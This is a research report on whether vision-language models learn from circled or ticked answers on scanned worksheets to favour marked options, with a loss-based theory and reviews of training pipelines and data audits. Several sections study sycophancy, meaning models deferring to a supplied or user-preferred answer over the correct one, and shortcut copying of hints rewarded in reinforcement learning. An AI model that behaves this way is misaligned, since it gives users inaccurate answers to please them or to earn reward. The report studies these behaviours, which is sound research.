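# Marked answers in scanned worksheets and exams: do vision-language models learn that a marked answer is a correct one?

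## The hypothesis and what it would take to show it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input. Most produce text, so a user can photograph a page, ask a question about it and get a written answer. Developers train these models on image-text corpora, which are very large collections of images with captions, surrounding page text or transcriptions, mostly from the web. These collections include school worksheets, exam papers and textbook pages.

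For example, a scanned worksheet might have a question about which gas plants absorb, with four options from A to D and a pencil circle that a pupil or teacher drew around C. The page goes into the training data along with text that gives C as the answer. Later, a user uploads a different worksheet, also with C circled, and asks the trained model to solve the question, but the right answer is now B. The hypothesis is that the model will lean towards C anyway, because circled answers in its training data were usually correct. It would have acquired a prior, meaning an expectation it brings from training to any new input, that marked answers are right. This report calls any such page a marked page, and the sign that singles out an answer an answer mark. Answer marks include circles, ticks, filled bubbles, highlights, asterisks and handwritten entries.

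Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, found that several models shifted towards an option the researchers had marked in advance. One of the layouts imitated an ordinary web page, with one option highlighted in pale blue. The idea goes back to a passing remark in their forum post about the same experiments, where they said this format probably appears often in the screen-scraped data used to train such models. They didn't test this, and the remark is weaker than the hypothesis, since a layout can be common in training data without its highlights falling on correct answers.

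If the hypothesis is right, the model has learned a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Scores on the original arrangement could not have revealed this. Circled answers raise the same problem, because a model that solves the question and a model that copies the circled answer get the same score as long as the circled answers are right.

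Copying a circled answer is a shortcut only when the task is to solve the question. If someone uploads an answer key and asks for the answer to question 7, the model should read the circle.

### How a page becomes training data

Most current vision-language models have three parts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a version built at the Chinese company Alibaba, which has an image encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers. The connecting network merges each two-by-two block into one visual token, which the language model can process alongside ordinary tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then processes the image and text as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

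A pencil circle is small, so resolution matters. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing images into squares 16 pixels wide and using at most 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image, depending on the setting. At the lowest setting, a faint circle on a full page might be lost, and the model could then neither learn from it nor follow it. The Keye Team keeps images at their original size partly because the answer can depend on a small region of a document (*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

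The encoder has usually been trained beforehand. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million captioned images. Its training moves the numbers for an image closer to those for its own caption and further from those for other captions (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match, and doesn't write text. Qwen3-VL and Keye-VL-2.0 start from encoders in the SigLIP family, which is closely related to CLIP.

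Training the whole system then has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of images and text and learns to predict the next token. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on roughly two trillion. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Qwen3-VL's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on about 1.2 million example requests with good answers. The model then learned to imitate stronger models, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The kind of reward can vary a lot. In *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, StepFun's Multimodal Intelligence Team (2026) ran 600 rounds that rewarded answers a checker could verify, then 300 aimed at human preferences. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*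 (2026) describes the general recipe in much the same order. It also mentions a newer alternative, native multimodal pretraining, which brings images in early instead of attaching an encoder to a finished language model.

According to *More Than Seeing* (2026), the training error in that alternative counts only the text tokens, so predicting the pixels of a circle does not reduce it. The model can learn from the circle only if it makes the text after the image easier to predict. What the model learns from a marked page therefore depends on the accompanying text, which comes in several forms.

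Sometimes the text paired with a worksheet image is a caption. If the caption is "Year 6 science worksheet", the circle around an answer doesn't help the model predict those words. But many developers now rewrite captions, and the Qwen Team used a model to write longer ones that describe attributes and layout. Such a caption might well mention that C is circled, which would teach a model to notice marks but not to treat marked answers as correct.

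A page image can also come with a transcription of the page, which the model learns to predict. The Qwen Team converted 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, plus 4 million internal documents. StepFun's team used about 80 million full pages from books and academic papers. This training teaches the model to copy pencil marks if the transcription includes them and to ignore them if it doesn't. Ignoring the marks is the opposite of treating a marked answer as correct.

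Web pages and books often arrive as interleaved data, with the images in their original places among the text. A quiz site that shows a screenshot with C highlighted and then explains why the answer is C would be close to an ideal lesson in the shortcut. The developers of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) build interleaved sequences from PDFs and calculate a "visual gain", the difference the images make to how predictable the page's text is. An image that gives away the answer would score well on that measure. (Their pages come from the life sciences, chemistry and materials science, so probably few are worksheets.)

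Other training data consists of cleaned question-and-answer pairs. The Qwen Team prepared more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises and removed those with incomplete or incorrect answers. StepFun's team collected about 15 million education samples, including real exam images and workbook material. *FlipVQA* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this kind of cleaning. Its program splits a textbook PDF into blocks, uses a language model to match each question with its answer, even when the answers are at the back or in a separate volume, and filters out bad pairs. From 544 PDFs, it produced 83,834 questions, 13,842 of them with images.

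Clean textbook figures have no pupils' circles on them. If a photographed exam with a circled answer gets into the training data, its effect depends on where the recorded answer came from. If someone copied the recorded answer from the circle, then discarding wrong answers leaves only pages where the circle is right, which makes the circle a perfectly reliable cue for the model. If the recorded answer came from a separate key, pupils' mistakes stay in the data, and the model also sees circles that are wrong.

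### Five separate claims

The hypothesis bundles together five claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. Marked pages are common enough in image-text corpora for a model to learn from them.
2. The marks on those pages mostly fall on correct answers.
3. Training rewards using the mark, because the mark makes the answer text easier to predict than the question alone does.
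4. The trained model shows mark-following: it chooses an option more often because the option has a mark, whether or not it is correct.
5. The habit extends to other deference, that is, to giving way to an answer supplied by a user, an authority or a text.

To measure how common the marked pages are and how often the marks are right, someone would have to draw a random sample from a corpus, find the marked pages and solve the questions on them. Whether the pages are "common enough" is harder to judge, because nobody knows where the threshold lies. To test whether training rewards using the mark, one could take a partly trained model and compare how well it predicts the answer text with the mark in place and with it painted out.

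To test for mark-following, experimenters need a finished model and some pre-marked options, meaning options they mark in a test question before giving it to the model. A useful measure is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy when the mark is on the right answer minus accuracy when it is on a wrong one. A model that scores 90% in the first case and 60% in the second has a gap of 30 points, and a model that ignores marks has a gap near zero. To test whether mark-following extends to other kinds of deference, experimenters could check whether the models that follow marks most also defer most to users. It would be more informative to check whether training a model out of one habit weakens the other.

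Some of the five claims could be true while others are false. Marked pages could be common and mostly right, but post-training on checked answers could still have removed a model's habit of following marks. A model could also follow marks for reasons unrelated to marked pages. This second case is more awkward because mark-following is by far the easiest of the five claims to demonstrate.

### Other reasons a model might follow a mark

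A mark may steer the model towards one part of the image, as a drawn red circle does with CLIP in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023). If that is its only effect, the meaning of the mark shouldn't matter. Printing an option in oversized type should raise its chance of being chosen about as much as circling it does, and crossing an option out should make the model *more* likely to choose it.

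The model may instead treat the mark as a sign of what the user wants to hear. This would be sycophancy, meaning deference to the user's stated or implied view at the cost of accuracy. If so, a prompt that attributes the circle to an earlier owner of the worksheet should weaken the effect. The training-data explanation gives no obvious reason to expect this, since the circles on scanned pages were rarely the user's own.

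Many researchers would look for the cause in post-training instead. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may learn to agree with whatever answer has been suggested. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites work in which some kinds of sycophancy grew after such training, but calls the evidence mostly observational.

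Recent studies of text models make the simple form of this explanation hard to defend. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open model families. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These results don't rule out post-training as a cause, because it also includes supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training. During supervised fine-tuning, one model's score on the test of social sycophancy rose from 41% to 77%.

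Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, draw a distinction that seems more useful for circled answers, between deferring to a claim that comes with the question and dropping an answer because the user objects. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, varied its source (a professor, a stranger, even a note lying on the desk), and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. Every base model, meaning a model straight out of pretraining, already deferred to such claims and gave more weight to some sources than to others. Base models largely didn't drop an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model did. A circle on a page looks much more like a note on a desk than like an objection in conversation, so the natural guess is that deference to circled answers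 also comes from pretraining.

The timing still varies from model to model. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, across 30 lines of models and found yielding in most lines before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of dropping a verdict after a user stated the opposite opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when the developers added instruction-style data partway through. In Apertus v1 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

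All this makes an origin in pretraining more believable. But these models work on text, and they came to defer to supplied answers without any scanned worksheets. A vision-language model built on one of them might follow a circle just because the encoder registers that C is circled and the language model treats C as a supplied answer. This explanation requires no marked pages in the image-text corpus, and it is probably the most serious rival to the hypothesis. Comparing a vision-language model before and after its own post-training won't rule it out either. The Keye Team, for instance, started from a language model that could already follow instructions before it was trained on any images. A natively multimodal model would make a cleaner test.

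The experiment that would come closest to settling the matter would train the same model three times on the same corpus, once with the answer marks as they are, once with the marks painted out and once with the marks moved to random options, and then compare the accuracy gaps on pre-marked questions. Moving the marks to random options keeps them as eye-catching as before but removes their link with correctness. If the gap shrinks in that version, marked pages cause at least part of the habit. If the gap is the same in all three, the cause lies elsewhere. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, which would be expensive at two trillion tokens per run, or to have counted marked pages in a large corpus. Fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand doctored worksheets would be much cheaper. It could show that a model can learn the habit from marks, but not that models learned it from pages on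 the web.

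## Theory: when predicting the answer rewards trusting the mark

If a page image shows a question with one option circled, and the text after the image contains the answer, a model in pretraining can predict that text better by using the circle. A worked example illustrates how much better, but all its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 40% of marked pages are answer keys, which are always right, and 60% are student work, where the marked answer is right 70% of the time. A marked answer is then right with probability 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82.

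### What a mark is worth

Language models usually train on log loss. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero when p is 1, and each halving of p adds 0.693 nats.

A model that has no idea how to solve a four-option question gives each option 25%, so its loss on the answer is −ln(0.25) = 1.386 nats. A model that has learned how reliable marks are can give the marked option 82% and each of the others 6%. Its average loss is

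−(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.06) = 0.669 nats.

The mark saves 0.717 nats, slightly more than narrowing the four options down to two would.

Most models have some ability to solve the question themselves, though. Suppose a model's own attempt gives option A a 90% probability and the other three options 3.3% each, and B is circled on the page. The chance of this mark is 0.82 if B is correct and 0.06 if another option is correct, because wrong marks spread over three options. The mark is therefore about 13.7 times as likely if B is correct than if it is not (0.82/0.06). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each option's starting probability by the chance of seeing this mark if that option is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

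| Option | Before the mark | Chance of a mark on B | Product | After the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.06 | 0.0540 | 63% |
| B | 3.3% | 0.82 | 0.0273 | 32% |
| C | 3.3% | 0.06 | 0.0020 | 2% |
| D | 3.3% | 0.06 | 0.0020 | 2% |

The model still answers A, but with much less confidence. It would switch to B only if its initial probability for A had been below 82%, the reliability of the mark.

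This calculation assumes that, given the correct answer, the mark is independent of the model's own evidence. So on questions the model gets wrong, students must be no more likely than usual to make a mistake or to pick the same wrong option. This is probably false, because hard questions are often hard for both, and a model trained on a lot of human text may share popular misconceptions with students. A mark that agrees with the model's answer is then weaker confirmation than the formula implies.

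The value of the mark also depends on how good the model already is. The next table gives the average loss for models with different levels of confidence in their best answer, assuming that a model with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

| Confidence in own answer | Loss without the mark | Loss with the mark | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 1.386 | 0.669 | 0.717 |
| 60% | 1.112 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
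| 90% | 0.435 | 0.254 | 0.181 |
| 99% | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.020 |

The guesser gains about 36 times as much from the mark as the model that is right 99% of the time. Training therefore rewards following the mark most strongly at the start, and later mainly on questions that are still hard for the model.

### When following a mark is sound

On pages like the training pages, shifting a prediction towards the marked answer is good inference. To allow for this when measuring shortcuts, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, work out how much an ideal classifier would rely on the easy cue and count only the reliance beyond that as "shortcut bias".

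Trusting the mark becomes a problem when marks are less reliable than they were in training. If someone marks options at random, a mark is right only 25% of the time and carries no information. A model that can't solve the questions and still gives marked options a probability of 82% then has an average loss of 2.160 nats, much worse than guessing. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target during training and none in deployment, and the random mark fits this definition. But if a real pupil is right 70% of the time, a circle on their homework is still evidence, and the model's only mistake is to treat it as 82% likely to be right.

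Small gains in training can also produce large effects in a test. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its own answer on every question and always gives its most probable answer. Following marks raises its accuracy on training-like pages from 80% to 82%. In an experiment with pre-marked options, the same model would score 100% when the marks are right and 0% when they are wrong, a gap of 100 points. Real models' confidence varies from question to question, so their gaps should be smaller, but the size of a gap is a poor measure of how much the habit helped in training.

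A better model would tell answer keys from student work. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal predictor for data from mixed sources, which estimates how likely an input is to have come from each source and weights each source's prediction by that probability. In the example, a model that recognises an answer key should put all its probability on B. On a page it recognises as student work, it should give B only 19% and keep A at 75%. Training also rewards recognising the source when a model can't solve the questions, because doing so lowers the average loss from 0.669 to 0.564 nats. When nothing on the page shows its source, the model has to use the average of 82%.

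Text models can learn this kind of distinction. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a language model on statements that began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the data, and statements with the second never did. In a later round of training, the model absorbed new statements more readily if they began with the reliable string. The difference was small, but a printed heading such as "Answer key" is a much more obvious clue than a random string.

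Finished models also respond to a source's reliability when the prompt states it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, what percentage of earlier questions a source had got right. The higher the percentage, the more often the models adopted the source's wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging such changes of answer and don't assume that models calculate this way. The circle example doesn't assume it either.

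### Which training targets reward the shortcut

The 0.717-nat reduction in loss is possible only if the model has to predict the answer. If a training example pairs the worksheet image with "Answer: C", the full reduction is available at a single token.

When the training text includes a worked solution, the circle helps mainly at the first words that depend on the answer, such as the line in the gas question that mentions carbon dioxide. During training, the model predicts each token with the true earlier text in view, so by the time the solution reaches "the answer is C", the earlier lines have usually made the answer clear and the circle adds almost nothing. The circle's total reduction in prediction loss is the same as with a bare letter, but the model is also trained to predict the reasoning.

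Transcriptions and purely descriptive captions can teach a model to read marks but not to trust them, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the marked answer is correct (a later section covers experiments with captions that go beyond description). A model trained to transcribe a million worksheets on which every circled answer was wrong would learn to read circles just as well. This training still matters for the hypothesis, because it gives the model the skill it needs to exploit marks once other data rewards doing so.

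Reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. If the training images contain marks that are right 82% of the time, copying them earns the reward 82% of the time, which is better than solving any question the model would get right less often than that. Training on images without marks gives the model no chance to learn this strategy. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) proposes a test for text models that would carry over easily to worksheets. It counts a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is correct with a hint in the prompt and wrong after the hint is removed. The models it covers include some trained with reinforcement learning on prompts with hints. The equivalent test for a worksheet is erasing the circle and asking the model again.

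### Marks that mean "wrong"

On real school pages, a mark can mean that someone rejected an answer, rather than chose or endorsed it as assumed so far. Pupils strike out options to eliminate them, or cross out a first choice after changing their minds. Teachers put crosses beside mistakes, and sometimes circle them. When a teacher crosses out the pupil's B and writes C next to it, the page has two marked answers, and the teacher's is much more reliable. A cross can also select an option, as on a British ballot paper.

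A tick can mean "correct" or "incorrect", depending on the country. According to the Unicode Standard, a tick on a student's paper means "incorrect" in Finland and several other European countries. The sign for "correct" there looks like a slanted stroke with a dot on each side. Swedish and Norwegian teachers also tick wrong answers, and write R for right ones. In Japan, a circle is the usual sign for a correct answer, and a tick or a cross commonly means the answer is wrong.

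This variety weakens the crude rule that any marked answer is right, and with enough wrong marks the link between marks and correct answers would disappear, which is the idea behind one of the repairs discussed later. But the variety also rewards a finer rule. Suppose teachers have graded all the student work in the example, with a tick for right and a cross for wrong. A model that recognises student work but reads only the pupils' circles has an average loss of 0.940 nats on those pages. If it also reads the teachers' signs, it has no loss on the 70% of answers with ticks. On the 30% with crosses it has a loss of ln 3 = 1.099 nats, because a cross rules out one option and leaves three. The average is then 0.330 nats.

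The language of a page could also indicate which convention applies, so a model trained on enough Finnish schoolwork could learn to read Finnish ticks correctly. A model trained on only a little might well apply the American meaning. Ticks, circles and crosses are therefore not interchangeable ways to mark an option when testing models.

### Why networks prefer easy cues

An ideal learner would rely on marks exactly as much as the marks' accuracy justifies. Neural networks often rely more than that on cues that are easy to learn, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

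Hermann and colleagues distinguish how often a cue agrees with the right label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability). They built artificial data with one feature that was right 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but easier to extract. When the second feature was easy enough to extract, networks relied on it more than on the first. The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where an image classifier relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide.

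By that standard, a faint pencil circle on a full page is a poor candidate for a shortcut, because it covers so few pixels. But finding the circle takes a single step of perception, while solving a physics problem takes many steps. For most questions that require substantial work, using the circle is probably still easier than working out the answer.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows how an easy cue can block a harder one. Once a network gets examples right using a feature it learned quickly, those examples produce little further training signal, and slower features may never develop. In the circle example, with log loss, the correction to the right option's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that option. For a model that is guessing, 1 − p is 0.75 on every page. Once the model trusts marks at 82%, it falls to 0.18 on pages where the mark is right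 and rises to 0.94 where the mark is wrong. The average drops from 0.75 to 0.32, and more than half of that 0.32 comes from the wrongly marked pages.

So wrong marks in the training data keep some pressure on the model to learn to solve the questions. If a cleaning step removes every page with a wrong mark, the correction can shrink towards zero, and the pressure shrinks with it. In experiments where all features were perfectly predictive, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied only on the simplest one. A more reliable mark may also be easier to learn, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available the more closely it tracked the true label.

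Even if most exercises in a training corpus have no marks and a model learns to solve questions from those, it could also learn to copy marked answers, because it can use different strategies on different pages. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple cues existed only for some subgroups of the data, and networks used them there while keeping complex features for the rest. A vision-language model might likewise solve clean questions and copy from marked ones, in which case its scores on ordinary tests would not reveal the habit. If marks are rare, however, their rarity could protect the model from this shortcut. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", found that frequent features hinder the learning of rare ones.

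A model might rely on the mark even if it can solve the questions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples. One feature always gave the right label, and another agreed with it 90% of the time but had values ten times as large. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, then scored below 40% on new data where the second feature was usually wrong. It had used the second feature for most examples and memorised random noise to handle the exceptions. Memorising exceptions should be harder in pretraining, where a model may see a page only once or a few times.

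Vision-language models are mostly built on transformers, and the evidence on transformers is mixed. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on artificial puzzles and found that they learned unreliable cues well but had difficulty learning complex ones. With two cues of moderate difficulty and at least 80,000 examples, they learned to use the better cue. With five easy cues that were right 60% of the time and one perfect but very complex cue, they failed to learn the perfect one. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found that noise adds to this problem. When they randomly corrupted the inputs, transformers often settled on a rule simpler than the true one, while scoring close to the best possible on the corrupted data. A badly scanned question with a clear circle on it is a similar case.

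Marty and colleagues offer the best account of how the amount of data affects which rule a model learns. In their theory, a learner picks the rule that minimises the length of the rule's description plus its excess loss per example times the number of examples. If a mark-reading rule took 10,000 nats to describe (another invented number), the theory would favour it after about 14,000 marked questions for a model that was otherwise guessing. For a model that was already right 99% of the time, it would take more than 500,000. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second set-up, where the watermarks were the most predictive feature but hard to learn, more data moved the networks from shape to watermarks. The predicted switching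 points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976.

For marked pages, this suggests that more data won't fully stop a model from treating marked answers as correct. It should weaken the crude rule that marked answers are right, but it could also teach the model what answer keys look like, and the model would then be misled by a worksheet that someone had made to look like one.

Nearly all of these experiments trained small networks from scratch, so the easy cue had an advantage from the start. Many vision-language models are built from a language model that can already answer a lot of school questions before it is trained on images. For those questions, the answer may be easier to extract than a pencil mark, in which case the theory predicts little mark-following. The theory predicts more mark-following on questions that the language model can't answer, or that depend on a diagram the model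 has to learn to read.

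## What audits of training data have found

No published audit seems to have counted marked pages in a large image-text corpus. Obvious candidates for such a count are LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool, which pair billions of web images with captions; OBELICS and MINT-1T, which keep images in place among the text of a page; and FinePDFs, which consists entirely of PDFs. Researchers have examined some of these corpora closely, but for other things. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies of LAION-5B and DataComp mostly dealt with sexually explicit content, toxicity and bias. A large share of the images in LAION-2B contain text, as a later section describes, but that text could be on clothing, forms or anything else.

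There is no direct evidence on how common marked pages are in training data, or on how often their marks are right. The closest precedent is a search for drawn circles in photographs.

### Red circles in CLIP's training data

*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* tested whether drawing on a picture could direct CLIP to one part of it. CLIP doesn't write text, so the researchers gave it a matching task. They drew a red circle around one body part at a time in photographs of birds, then used CLIP to score each circled version against phrases such as "an image of the beak". Matching at random would put 8.2% of the names in the right place. Cropping the photograph around the part placed 15.8% correctly, and the red circle placed 46.5%. An extra step that pushed the names towards different places raised the red circle's score to 58.2%.

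CLIP was not deliberately taught about circles, so the researchers searched its training data for them. They had no access to the full set of 400 million images and used YFCC15M, a subset of openly licensed photographs. They trained a classifier to recognise drawn annotations, ran it on 6 million photographs, and checked the 10,000 highest-scoring ones by hand. They found annotations in 70, or about one in every 86,000 photographs searched. Of the annotations, 73% were circles and the rest were rectangles, and 65% were red. Red circles appeared in about 31 of the 70 photographs (44%).

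The 0.001% rate is a lower bound, because the classifier may have given low scores to some annotated photographs and nobody looked at the other 5.99 million. If the same rate held for all 400 million of CLIP's training images, about 4,700 would be annotated, some 2,000 of them with red circles. The true number could easily be higher, because YFCC15M comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and people probably draw on pictures more often for news sites and forums.

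The researchers then compared different kinds of marker on the bird task. In the table, the averages for shapes cover several colours and sizes, and the averages for colours cover circles of several sizes.

| Marker | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 33.5% | 46.5% |
| Arrow | 28.3% | 36.3% |
| Square | 24.1% | 36.3% |
| Cross | 21.5% | 34.5% |
| Red circle | 36.4% | 46.5% |
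| Green circle | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| Purple circle | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Blue circle | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| Yellow circle | 32.4% | 40.8% |

They attribute red's lead to people's tendency to annotate in red. If standing out were all that mattered, purple should have won, since it is rarer in photographs. This is plausible, but red beat green by only about two points, while results for red circles varied by about five points either way depending on their size. The annotated photographs don't fit the explanation very neatly either. Yellow was the second most common colour among the annotations but the worst in the test, and arrows worked better than squares despite not appearing among the annotations at all. I would not read much into how well the photographs fit, because there were only 70, found by a classifier that may have been better at spotting some shapes than others.

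The effect grew with the size of the model and of its training set. Among CLIP models trained on 400 million images, the smallest matched 19.1% of the bird parts and a larger one matched 47.9%. Models about as big as the larger one, but trained on 15 million images, matched between 15.0% and 24.6%. Some of this growth comes from processing images in finer detail rather than from size itself. Giving the larger model images 336 pixels wide raised its score from 47.9% to 58.2%. Current vision-language models are far bigger and work at much higher resolution, so marks this rare could affect them more.

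More data did not always help. A model of the same size trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many images as CLIP's training set, reached only 33.9%. The researchers suspect that LAION's filtering favoured attractive images and removed annotated ones, but they did not search LAION-2B to check. If they are right, similar filters would probably remove many scanned worksheets, since few are attractive. StepFun, for example, uses aesthetic scores when pairing images from web pages with descriptions (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*), but its 80 million document pages enter the training data separately.

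The result most relevant to worksheets is that a red circle also changed how CLIP labelled people. The researchers had CLIP label 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 photographs of people, using positive labels such as "honest man", neutral ones such as "man", and criminal ones such as "thief". With the circle added, the version of CLIP that had done best on birds gave criminal labels to 80.9% of the generated faces, up from 63.9%, and to 47.9% of the photographs, up from 29.8%. Three other models of the same design shifted the same way. A fifth, with a different design, gave fewer criminal labels to the generated faces and slightly more to the photographs.

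The researchers guess that CLIP had seen police footage and missing-person reports with people circled. If so, CLIP learned from its training data that a mark, though rare, can have a meaning as well as point at something. "Circled people tend to be suspects" has the same form as "circled answers tend to be right", and no other finding about training data comes as close to the hypothesis. But nobody counted how many circled people in the data were suspects, and 31 photographs would have been too few to tell.

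### What developers disclose about exercises

School exercises are much more common in recent training data than circles were in YFCC15M. The largest collection disclosed so far belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. Its *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 100 million K-12 exercises (kindergarten to the end of secondary school), tens of millions of Chinese adult-education problems and several million English questions with images. ByteDance obtained its science and mathematics data by web crawling and manual annotation, and put the K-12 exercises through "a rigorous cleaning and reformulation process". The description of this process doesn't mention marks.

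To prepare its 60 million exercises, the Qwen Team discarded corrupted images, translated exercises between Chinese and English, and put the answers into standard formats (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). StepFun's 15 million education samples range from school subjects to driving tests and accountancy exams. The real exam images among them are of geometry problems, where a pupil's mark might be a line drawn on the figure.

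None of this shows whether cleaning removes the circle around an answer. Suppose a developer has a photograph of a used workbook page with C circled. The developer could crop out the diagram and discard the rest, including the circle, or reject the page as messy. The developer could also transcribe the question, verify the answer, and keep the photograph unchanged, so that the model would see a circled C paired with C as the correct answer. All three would count as cleaning and reformulation. The developers also don't say how many of their exercises have images, or how many images show pages that someone had written on.

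Some filters could favour marked pages. For one part of its post-training data, the Qwen Team removed visual mathematics problems that a text-only model could solve without the image, to keep problems that require the image. But a problem that is too hard for the text-only model also passes this filter, even if its image shows the answer circled.

*Youtu-VL* (2026), from Tencent, describes a different approach, which probably discourages a model from treating a marked answer as correct. The team scored each science exercise on criteria that included the correctness of its answer, and had a model write fuller solutions. The team then rendered the text of questions onto images to imitate photographed exam papers, adding paper grain, shadows, blur and rotation. The description of this method doesn't mention pupils' marks, so a model trained on these images would practise solving exam questions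 without a circled answer to copy.

Youtu-VL also departs from the usual practice of training models to predict only text. It turns each image into tokens from a visual vocabulary of 150,000 entries and learns to predict those too, with half the weight given to text. This could in principle teach the model where circles tend to fall, even on pages whose text never states the answer. It is unclear whether the visual tokens are detailed enough to record a pencil circle.

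Teaching videos are another likely source of marked pages. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a corpus built from 75,000 YouTube videos, found by searching for 3,915 school topics. The researchers saved a frame whenever the picture changed substantially, 6.5 million in all, and placed the frames in order among the transcribed speech and on-screen text. If a teacher works through a multiple-choice question, the corpus could contain a frame with the answer circled, followed by an explanation that arrives at the same answer. Such marks would nearly always be right. However, a small circle might not change the picture enough to trigger a new frame, and the researchers did not count how often marked answers appear.

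The researchers tested how readily models use an answer already in the prompt. They further trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on either the video corpus or an equally large sample of OBELICS. In their "Cheat Test", the prompt included a worked example identical to the question, with its answer. On the visual mathematics test MathVista, this raised the video-trained model's accuracy by 51 points, from 43.4% with an ordinary example to 94.1%. The OBELICS-trained model gained 39 points, from 28.5% to 67.7%. The researchers count this as a strength, and it is one, because the supplied answer was always right. They did not try wrong answers, so the test can't show whether the models would copy those too. The results do suggest that the choice of pretraining corpus affects how readily a model copies a supplied answer.

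Developers also deliberately train models on drawn marks. ByteDance's training data for Seed1.5-VL includes questions about regions marked on an image, and screenshots with markers drawn over buttons and menus. These examples teach the model that a mark shows which part of the image matters, whereas CLIP learned what a circle means from a few stray examples. This training makes it harder to trace mark-following to worksheets, because a model could follow a circled answer after learning about marks entirely from photographs and screenshots.

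### Exams and résumés in web crawls

Web crawls contain exams with printed solutions. Wilkening, Moured and colleagues (2024), in *ACCSAMS*, collected exams from Common Crawl to make them accessible to blind students. They searched eight crawls from mid-2022 to the end of 2023 for PDFs with "exam" or the German "Klausur" in the web address. After removing false matches such as exam schedules, first by keyword and then by hand, they had 1,293 German and 900 English exams from 281 websites.

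Wilkening and colleagues' software uses two simple rules to find the solutions. It counts anything under a heading with a word like "solution" or "answer" as a solution, along with any block that contains colour. The second rule suggests that exam writers often print solutions in colour, which is a kind of answer mark. The researchers don't report how accurate the colour rule is or how many of the exams contain solutions.

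The collection can't show how common exams are on the web, because the search missed every exam without the keyword in its address and didn't cover worksheets or quizzes. Most of the listed subjects are university ones, and all the files are native PDFs, made on a computer rather than scanned. A pupil's pencil circle around an answer would therefore be very unusual in them.

Scans are easier to look for in FinePDFs, which contains 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). A classifier separates PDFs with embedded text, which software extracts, from PDFs whose pages are only images, which a model reads. Scanned worksheets should mostly be in the second group, so an auditor could start there. The auditor would need the original PDFs, because FinePDFs keeps only the text.

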